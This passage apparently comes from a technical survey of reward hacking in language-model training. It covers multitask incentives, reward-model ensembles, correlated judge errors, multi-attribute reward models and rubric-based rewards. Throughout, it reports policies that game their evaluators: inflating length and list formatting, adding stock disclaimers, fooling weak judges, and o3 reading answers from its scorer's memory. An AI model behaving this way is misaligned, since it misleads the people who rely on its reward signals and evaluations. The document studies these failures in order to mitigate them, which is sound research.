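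One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her own rating. That is a failure of measurement, and paying her for other skills as well would not have made the test scores more accurate.

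In their model, a worker divides their attention between tasks, giving each extra hour to whichever task earns the most. The worker will keep working on two tasks only if an extra hour on either earns the same. If the employer cannot measure one of the tasks, an extra hour on it earns nothing, so an employer who wants both done must also set the bonus for the other to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a builder who renovates a house. The builder's punctuality is easy to measure, but courtesy and attention to detail are not. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worth nothing without courtesy and attention to detail. They prove that the best contract of the usual form, a wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, has no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable. The result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide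 it between tasks as the employer asks.

A language model also learns useful habits from its training text before anyone rewards it. Adding a channel for an easily measured extra can therefore do more harm than good if it draws effort away from a quality that has no channel. The parallel is loose, because reward changes a policy instead of motivating it, and a policy has no wage. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to train less, or not at all, on the measurable quality.

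Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend a larger bonus for basic skills if teaching them also makes advanced skills easier to teach, and a smaller bonus, or in some cases a penalty, if the two compete for the teacher's attention. Rewarding code that runs without errors probably helps a model write correct code, while rewarding brevity may compete with explaining the answer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, so that strong incentives for the first kind do not take attention away from the second. For language models, that might mean training one model to solve a problem and another to shorten the solution.

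In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI training. They prove that a quality without a channel never gets more than the optimal effort, and usually gets less. They also expect coverage to shrink as systems acquire more tools, because each tool can go wrong alone or in combination with any other. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities that need checking, and 20 tools create at least 210. If the evaluation budget grows only as fast as the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers tends towards zero.

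However, Wang and Huang assume that each check covers only one quality. A test of a finished program can expose faults in many combinations of tools at once, so their conclusion is probably too pessimistic for tasks that have such a test.

### Each new channel needs a weight

To predict which qualities a policy will favour, Wang and Huang define a *distortion index* for each quality:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ)

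Here w is the true weight of the quality and r is its weight in the reward, or zero if it has no channel. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the reward, rather than the designers' real objective, drives the policy's behaviour. If human raters have trouble telling an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error, a reward model trained on their judgments will give too much weight to pleasing the user. The index for that quality will then be high, which predicts flattery. Wang and Huang propose computing the index before deployment, using the reward model to estimate r and surveys or expert opinion to estimate w.

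They also state that a rewarded quality gets too little effort whenever r is below w. This is a mistake, because only relative weights matter. In the effort example, if the reward gives accuracy and clarity half their true weight and completeness none, accuracy and clarity still get 4.5 units of effort each, when 3 would be best.

Relative weights also determine whether a new channel is worth having. Suppose accuracy and clarity both have the correct weight of 1, and the designer adds a channel for completeness with weight k. To maximise the weighted sum, the policy divides its effort in the ratio 1 : 1 : k². The results are:

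| Weight on completeness | True value |
|---|---|
| 0 (no channel) | 4.24 |
| 1 (correct) | 5.20 |
| 2 | 4.90 |
| 4 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 3.56 |

The new channel is an improvement at any weight below 4, so the designer doesn't have to set the weight precisely. Above 4, leaving completeness out would be better.

Smith and colleagues list how to choose relative scales as an unsolved problem with their approach. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns more broadly that every component added to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent trained on the weighted sum of five components kept increasing its reward after about 1,300 steps while its accuracy fell.

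### Accepting only Pareto improvements

A designer can avoid choosing weights by accepting a change of policy only if it is a Pareto improvement in the channels' average scores. Let v₁, …, v_d be these averages. Suppose that the true objective depends on nothing else,

J* = f(v₁, …, v_d),

and that f rises whenever one of the scores rises and the others stay the same. Now take any change that the designer would accept, and update the scores in f one at a time. Each update either raises f or leaves it as it was, and at least one raises it. The true objective therefore goes up. The designer does not need to know f for this to work, so there are no weights to get wrong.

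But this rule also blocks many worthwhile changes. For example, a household that weights rooms and breakages equally would gain if its robot stopped rushing and took care, but the rule forbids the change because the room count would fall. More channels make the rule stricter. If a random change is equally likely to raise or lower each of ten independent channels, it has about one chance in a thousand of lowering none of them.

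The guarantee also fails if the true objective depends on anything besides the average scores. Suppose completeness has no channel. Moving effort on accuracy, clarity and completeness from 1, 1 and 7 to 4.5, 4.5 and 0 raises both measured scores, so the rule accepts the change even though the true value falls from 4.65 to 4.24. The rule accepts sweeping shards out of the camera's view for the same reason. Training also uses estimates from a limited number of answers, so an apparent Pareto improvement may be due to chance.

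Even with accurate channels for every quality that matters, the average scores may not be enough. Suppose one channel gives 1 point for an accurate answer, another gives 1 point for a readable answer, and a reader can use only answers that are both. Compare two policies:

| Policy | Both rewards | Exactly one reward | Neither | Average on each channel | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
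| B | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

When policy B earns exactly one reward, the two rewards are equally likely, so each channel averages 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. Switching from A to B is a Pareto improvement in average reward, yet the share of usable answers falls from 50% to 10%. The averages do not show that policy A succeeds or fails on both channels together, while policy B usually succeeds on only one. Neth notes the same limitation in applying the proxy model to uncertain outcomes, because people may care about correlations among attributes, which the average of each attribute leaves out.

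The designer can repair this case by adding a third channel for answers that are both accurate and readable. Its average would fall from 0.50 to 0.10, so the rule would reject the change. But the designer has to know that the combination matters. Ten qualities form 45 pairs, plus larger combinations.

### A fixed total is still one proxy

Training usually combines the channels into a total and maximises its average, without checking that each channel holds up. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the total for an answer y to a prompt x as

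R_f(x,y) = f(R₁(x,y), …, R_K(x,y)),

where R₁ to R_K are the channels and f is the aggregation rule. However many channels go into it, R_f gives one number for each answer, so the definition of a hackable pair from Skalse and colleagues applies to it unchanged, just as it does to a weighted sum. Policies A and B show that the sum of the accuracy and readability rewards is hackable: changing from A to B raises the average sum from 1.00 to 1.10 and lowers joint success from 0.50 to 0.10.

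Li and colleagues reserve the term *multi-reward hacking* for a more serious case, in which every policy that maximises R_f scores lower on the true objective than some policy with a lower R_f. They call this "a property of the aggregate, not of any individual channel". It can occur even when every channel measures something desirable. In their experiments, an easily earned reward often displaced correctness.

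An extra channel can still make the total a better proxy. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of c points for answers that are both accurate and readable. Policy A then averages 1 + 0.5c and policy B averages 1.1 + 0.1c, so A scores higher if the bonus is above 0.25. Other hacks are still possible. With a bonus of 1 point, a policy whose answers always have exactly one of the two qualities averages 1.0, although none of its answers is any use to the reader. It outscores a policy that achieves both qualities in 30% of its answers and neither in the rest, which averages 0.9.

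## Using several measures of the same quality

The reward for a language model often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the language model learns to produce more of it. One precaution is to train an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that estimate the same quality, and combine their scores. An extra model helps only where its errors differ from those of the others.

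### Ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k that k reward models give to an answer:

- *Mean*: (R₁ + … + R_k)/k.
- *Worst case*: the lowest of the k scores.
- *Mean minus a penalty for disagreement*: the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

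Suppose three reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Poor, but two models overrate it | 2, 9, 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Poor, but all three overrate it | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks both poor answers above the sound one. The other two rules reject the answer that only two models overrate, but no rule helps when all three models make the same mistake.

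The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which determine only the difference between the scores. One model could therefore rank the answers to a prompt the same way as the others but score each of them five points lower, so its score would nearly always be the lowest. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) addressed this by adding a term to each reward model's training objective that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

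### Why disagreement is a warning

Preference data determine a reward model's scores only for answers similar to those in the data. For other answers, the scores depend partly on chance details of training, such as the network's random initial parameters. Models trained on the same data can therefore give different scores to unfamiliar answers even when their scores for familiar ones are similar.

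Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models from T5 language models of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task. On held-out data similar to the training data, their accuracy barely varied, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 new answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

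Training a policy makes the disagreement worse. Wang and colleagues explain that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. Coste and colleagues found that the variance among their reward models rose almost threefold when they trained a policy on the mean score. With noisy training labels, the variance rose by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean, but by only about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement. A policy trained on the mean can get a higher reward from answers that any one model overrates, and the penalty removes much of that gain.

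### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues simulated human judgment with a reward model that had 7 billion parameters. It labelled pairs of answers, and from these labels they trained groups of five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. They then optimised against the small models using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

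In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles finished about 30% better than single models on the simulated true objective, and up to about 75% better with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the true score still fell in the later stages under the mean rule, but not under the worst-case rule or the disagreement penalty.

In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced the decline, but eliminating it also required a small *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting policy. A weight of 0.01 was enough. With a single reward model, preventing the decline took a weight of 0.2, which held back performance considerably. Four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

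These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. The labels came from the true objective and contained only random errors, whereas human raters also make consistent mistakes, such as preferring longer answers. Every model trained on their judgments can learn the same mistakes.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got less encouraging results. In one test, reward models chose the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. The rule for combining the scores mattered little, and the mean usually did about as well as any other.

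The policies nevertheless learned several hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded:

- On a task of giving helpful replies, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

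Disagreement between the reward models did not reveal these hacks. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. If longer summaries tended to be preferred in the training data, all the models may extrapolate that tendency to lengths outside the data.

### Averaging the models themselves

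Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) proposed combining several reward models into a single network. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averaged each parameter, or weight, across the copies. This works only because the shared starting point keeps the copies similar enough for their average to be a functioning network.

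Weight averaging also suppresses quirks that only some of the copies learn. In a simplified model, Ramé and colleagues showed that if each copy has probability p of learning to use a feature, the feature's influence is proportional to p with score averaging and to p² with weight averaging. A quirk that 20% of copies learn therefore keeps 20% of its full influence with score averaging and 4% with weight averaging. A feature that every copy learns keeps all of its influence either way, so a preference for length shared by all the copies would survive.

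On a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged weights of several reward models beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model. Averaging more reward models delayed the point at which quality collapsed, but peak quality was no higher with ten than with six.

This method requires shared pretraining, which is a limitation because Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles were stronger when their members were pretrained differently. Other efficient designs involve a similar compromise. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a shared network with three output layers and found that it did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with small separate add-ons inside the network resisted hacking better than ensembles with only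 separate output layers.

### What shared errors do to three judges

Suppose three judges each pass 10% of bad answers, and an answer earns its reward only if all three pass it. If their errors are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of bad answers get through. If instead half of each judge's errors are common to all three, at least 5% get through, which is fifty times as many. Adding more judges could reduce the rate as far as the designer liked if their errors were independent, but never below 5% if they all shared those common errors.

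Searching for high scores widens the practical difference. If a policy generates several bad answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one passes all three judges is:

| Bad answers generated | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |

Reinforcement learning then makes any output that passed more likely. Independent errors between the measures delay this process but don't rule it out, because training can involve many thousands of attempts.

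Two recent theoretical papers extend the point from passing and failing to numerical scores. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) considered policies trained on the mean of n reward models. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy's true performance approaches that of a policy trained on the true objective as n grows, and the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the one that the biased score favours.

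Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part c common to all J judges and a part u specific to that judge. When these parts are independent, the variance of the error in the mean score is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding judges reduces the second term but not the first. Disagreement among the judges depends only on u, so it contains no information about c. Three scores of 8 could mean that the answer deserves an 8, or that it deserves a 3 and all three judges overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab proved that no calculation using the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions.

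Checking for contradictions only partly solves this problem. A judge that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them, so a designer can find some errors without knowing the right answers. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a shared error can be consistent, in which case this check misses it.

### How far the errors of current judges coincide

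Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, and often choose models from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

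Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same basic architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but other good judges are more likely to make the same ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no linear association and 1 means identical errors. For k judges with average correlation φ, the number of *effective votes* is

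k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

This gives 2.18 for the nine judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. The best judge beat the panel on two other sets of items. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers.

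Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the judges' error rates of about 30% are higher than one would expect on clearer questions. But the overlap does not depend on such items. On a test of preferences between answers, which is closer to what a reward model does, the panel had only 2.0 effective votes.

Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built to make decisions. Both kinds graded answers against written criteria, and their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at length. The paper lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, conventions missing from the written criteria and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot separate them.

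These studies measured judges on fixed sets of questions, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against a panel of judges. The policy solved school mathematics problems, and its reward was how confident four models from different families were, on average, that the solution was right. Accuracy improved at first but declined with longer training, while the panel's reward continued to rise. Three outside evaluators from different families therefore did not prevent hacking. The fourth evaluator was the policy itself, which probably weakened the panel, and the test used the mean rather than a more cautious rule.

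### Finding judges that err differently

Judging by the experiments, varying the random seed for fine-tuning is the easiest way to make reward models differ but helps least, while varying the pretraining seed helps more. Training them on different preference data should help with mistakes that come from the raters. Eisenstein and colleagues found more hacking when they evaluated their policies with a model that had not seen the preference data than with one trained on those data.

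It also makes sense to avoid judges from the policy's own model family. Kim and colleagues found that judges tend to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Adding a measure that uses a different kind of evidence should help most, although the studies above do not compare this directly with the other changes. Two cameras can both miss shards under a rug, but counting the vases on the shelf reveals the breakage wherever the pieces went. Similarly, developers can run a program on test cases as well as asking a model to read it. Tests can also be exploited, as when o3 took the answer from its scorer's memory, but persuasive comments in the code will not make a failing program pass.

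### Measuring the overlap before training

To measure shared errors, a designer needs answers whose quality is known from a source other than the judges. The simplest procedure is to collect bad answers, run every judge on them and count how many are passed by all the judges. Correlations between pairs of judges are not enough to determine this number. Suppose again that each of three judges passes 10% of bad answers, and that any two judges both pass 5% of them. If this 5% is the same for every pair, all three judges pass 5% of bad answers, but if each pair has a completely different 5%, no bad answer is passed by all three. The correlation between any two judges is 0.44 in both cases.

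The outside measure of quality has errors too. Subtracting it from each judge's score puts its error into every difference, where it is indistinguishable from an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checking program and a judge that is not on the panel. The errors of these measures do not affect the covariance between the differences from one measure and the differences from the other.

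Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show how to predict what a combined score would do to a policy. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its score, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A designer can apply this formula to answers sampled from the starting model and see which kinds would become common. Suppose good answers score 1, weak answers score 0, and a worthless hack that fools the whole panel scores 3:

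| Policy | Good | Weak | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 6% | 49% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | under 1% | 98% |

Light training improves the policy, but heavier training ruins it. The designer could repeat the calculation for different panels and combining rules without training anything.

The prediction's accuracy depends on the sample of answers. In the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though a small β required more. With 1,000 samples, a hack that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the starting model's answers has a 90% chance of not appearing. Yet with the scores above and β = 0.25, it would make up more than a third of the trained policy's answers. To find hacks this rare, a designer can train a policy briefly against the panel, have people or tests check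 its highest-scoring answers, and add the failures to the sample.

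## Scoring different qualities separately

Averaging several reward models does not remove a bias that they all share, such as a preference for long answers. Scoring length, correctness and other qualities separately at least makes such a bias visible. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the example of an answer that gets 40% of its reward from helpfulness and 60% from length. With that breakdown, developers can correct the weights.

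### Predicting ratings for several attributes

Reward models that learn from comparisons usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If A scores one point more than B, people should prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. But a comparison does not record how much better one answer was, or in what respect, so a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 produces the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

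Ratings of separate attributes keep that information. *HelpSteer* (2023) is a dataset of 37,000 answers rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. A language model trained on such data converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and a final layer predicts each rating as a weighted sum of those numbers. Training reduces the squared differences between the predicted and actual ratings. The predicted ratings form a reward vector with one channel per attribute.

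Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 attributes drawn from eight datasets. A second, small network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights for combining the attribute scores, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and for little in a mathematics problem. Because this network's only input is the prompt, a policy cannot shift the weights in its favour by changing its answer, except in a conversation where its earlier answers have become part of the prompt.

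Most of the attributes were highly correlated with verbosity, so combining them with positive weights would have rewarded wordiness. ArmoRM therefore corrects each predicted rating rᵢ by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity.

The multiple λᵢ is set to bring the correlation with verbosity to zero on a reference dataset. The correlation may return once a policy produces answers unlike those in the dataset. The correction also lowers the scores of answers that are long for a good reason.

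ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. The ordinary reward model that supplied its network scored 83.6, and a model more than 40 times its size scored 89.3. RewardBench uses fixed answers, so these scores give little evidence of how well ArmoRM would resist exploitation by a policy trained against it.

### A length channel that training discards

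*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), published a few months before ArmoRM, uses a separate score for length to remove length bias from a reward model. The model has two output layers, or *heads*, on one shared network. One scores quality and the other length, and their sum has to predict which answers people preferred. Extra training terms push the length head's correlation with actual length towards 1 and the quality head's towards 0. Another term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they draw on different features of the network. The length head absorbs the raters' preference for long answers, and the designer discards it before reinforcement learning begins, so that only the quality head rewards the policy.

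The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students who compared answers of similar length preferred those from policies trained with ODIN. But some length bias remained. ODIN agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The latter figure was higher than the ordinary reward model's 39.3% but still below chance. Longer answers may have other features that increase reward, such as headings and extra examples.

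ODIN requires the designer to know the bias in advance and measure it, which is easy for length but hard for flattery. Many later methods don't change the reward model and instead penalise length directly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes two of them. DAPO deducts more the further an answer exceeds a length threshold. LEASH strengthens its penalty when answers exceed a target length and relaxes it when they fall short. Other researchers kept ODIN's two heads but trained the second to capture more than length.

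### Learning preferences and attributes together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, also use one shared network with two heads. The first head gives a single preference score, r_S, and learns from comparisons. The second gives a vector of attribute scores, **r**_M, and learns from ratings. Training minimises the sum of two averages:

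−log σ(r_S(x, y⁺) − r_S(x, y⁻)) over comparisons, where people preferred answer y⁺ to y⁻, and

‖**r**_M(x, y) − ratings‖² over rated answers.

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts and answers.

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why attribute scores should make hacking harder. If the reward includes several attributes, a policy has to do well on all of them, so a poor answer is less likely to score highly. Training on the ratings also changes the shared network, which should help even if the designer later uses only the preference score. A network trained only on comparisons learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones, which may be just length or formatting. A network that also has to predict correctness and coherence must represent those qualities, and the preference head can then use them.

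They support the second reason with a theorem. If the attribute ratings tend to rise with people's preferences, and some technical conditions hold, then the average attribute score of any answer is at least

c·r_S − ε

for some constants c and ε, neither of them negative. A high preference score therefore guarantees a minimum average on the attributes. The guarantee may be weak, however. The theorem assumes that the network's outputs are bounded, and in that case any two heads of this kind satisfy such an inequality if ε is large enough. The theorem does not show that ε is small.

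Zhang and colleagues trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on one collection of comparisons, then optimised policies on prompts from a different collection. They trained the attribute head only on rated answers that also appeared in the comparisons, so the benefit could not come from extra text. They used a larger reward model, trained on the second collection, as a stand-in for the true objective.

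| Reward model | True score in reinforcement learning | True score in best-of-n sampling |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM, which also trains the network to generate text | Rose | Fell |
| Separate preference and attribute models, averaged | Rose | Rose, but less than with an ordinary reward model |
| Joint model | Rose most | Rose most |

The separate attribute model lowered the average because it had learned little from the scarce ratings. Joint training made up for much of this. In a 7-billion-parameter network, the attribute head scored 66.0 on RewardBench when trained alone on 20,000 rated answers and 79.9 when trained jointly with 40,000 comparisons. The preference head also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a 2-billion-parameter network. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM using 20,000 rated answers, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

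The advantage was less clear with larger reward models. At 7 billion parameters, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear signs of hacking on unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still did better. Policies trained on the preference head alone did about as well as policies trained on both heads, so the attributes helped by making the preference score more accurate, and including them in the policy's reward added little or nothing.

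### Turning a checklist into a reward

Attributes such as coherence apply to every prompt. A *rubric* lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain or avoid, and a language model acting as judge marks each item as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, based on a reference answer. If item j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

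r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" items, which an answer meets by avoiding a particular mistake, had a weight of 0.9. Suppose the prompt describes severe chest pain, and the rubric has one item of each kind: tell the patient to call an ambulance (essential), explain the likely causes (important), use plain words (optional) and do not recommend exercise (pitfall). An answer that meets only the essential item and the pitfall item scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that meets every item except the essential one also scores 0.66, so only the separate item scores distinguish the two answers.

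Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with a judge that gave each answer a mark out of ten. Rubrics raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic items did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The best version had the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark out of ten, instead of adding up scores for each item. This suggests that much of the benefit came from telling the judge what to look for. The HealthBench result needs some caution because GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so any trick that fooled it would have looked like an improvement. The multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because they have fixed answers.

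Later systems are designed to reduce the judge's errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks items with exact programs where possible and shows the judge only the evidence needed for each remaining item. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), developers also add rubrics to tasks with checkable answers, because a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning.

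### How policies game rubrics

A policy can game a rubric by fooling the judge, or by giving a worse answer that still meets the items as written. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often policies exploited the judge that scored them during training. They trained policies on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three frontier models from different companies grade the same answers. At regular intervals, they took the rubric items that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that all three outside models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward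 trend.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited an item with several parts when the answer met only some of the parts, inferred claims the answer never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A better judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. The outside judges compared the original model's answers with those of the policy after its medical training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

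The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on items that require something to be present, and less than 9% on items that check for errors or unwanted content. A policy can meet more items of the first kind by writing more, and it can satisfy an item about consulting a doctor by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational and they ran each configuration only once.

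Format checks are even easier to satisfy without doing the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about charts and rewarded only the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its starting level, while accuracy rose to 1.1 times its starting level.

### Dropping rubric items at random

A shortcut that satisfies a common item, such as "well organised", earns reward at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random 30% or 50% of the items at each step. All answers to the same prompt face the same remaining items, so their scores stay comparable. A stronger judge, which played no part in training, marked the answers against full rubrics on separate test sets. For a policy with 8 billion parameters, its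 scores were:

| Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all items | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all items | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The best scores were similar with and without dropout, so a designer who could stop training at the right moment would gain little from using it. But finding that moment requires a trustworthy judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Dropping 60% of the items was slightly worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining items no longer covered all the qualities that mattered.

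Yang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Suppose two answers each lead the rest by 4 points, one because of a single item worth 4 points and the other because of four items worth 1 point each. If each item has an even chance of being left out, both lead by 2 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 4, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one item than for a broad improvement. On average, though, the same answers as before still earn higher rewards, which may be why the decline continues.

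Near-duplicate items weaken the method. If three items express the same requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only one time in eight. Grouping similar items and dropping each group as a whole raises this to one time in two. Yang and colleagues found that grouping improved results further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Whether every added channel is another weakness

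*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they give a policy fewer components to exploit. The effect of an extra channel can be written as a simple condition. Suppose some behaviour changes the existing reward by ΔR and the score on a new channel by Δc, and the new channel has weight k. Training favours the behaviour if

ΔR + kΔc > 0.

The new channel removes an existing hack if that hack lowers the channel's score enough to outweigh ΔR. The same channel can also create a new hack if some worthless behaviour raises its score without lowering the existing reward much.

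Yao and colleagues observed both effects in models that had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. Their first reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusing. Adding a check against reference answers reduced the share of responses that an outside judge classed as hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model, and from 18.3% to 11.9% in the largest. They then added a third component that looked for keywords as evidence that the model had used the image. Hacking rose by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points across all four model sizes, because a model could mention objects without identifying them.

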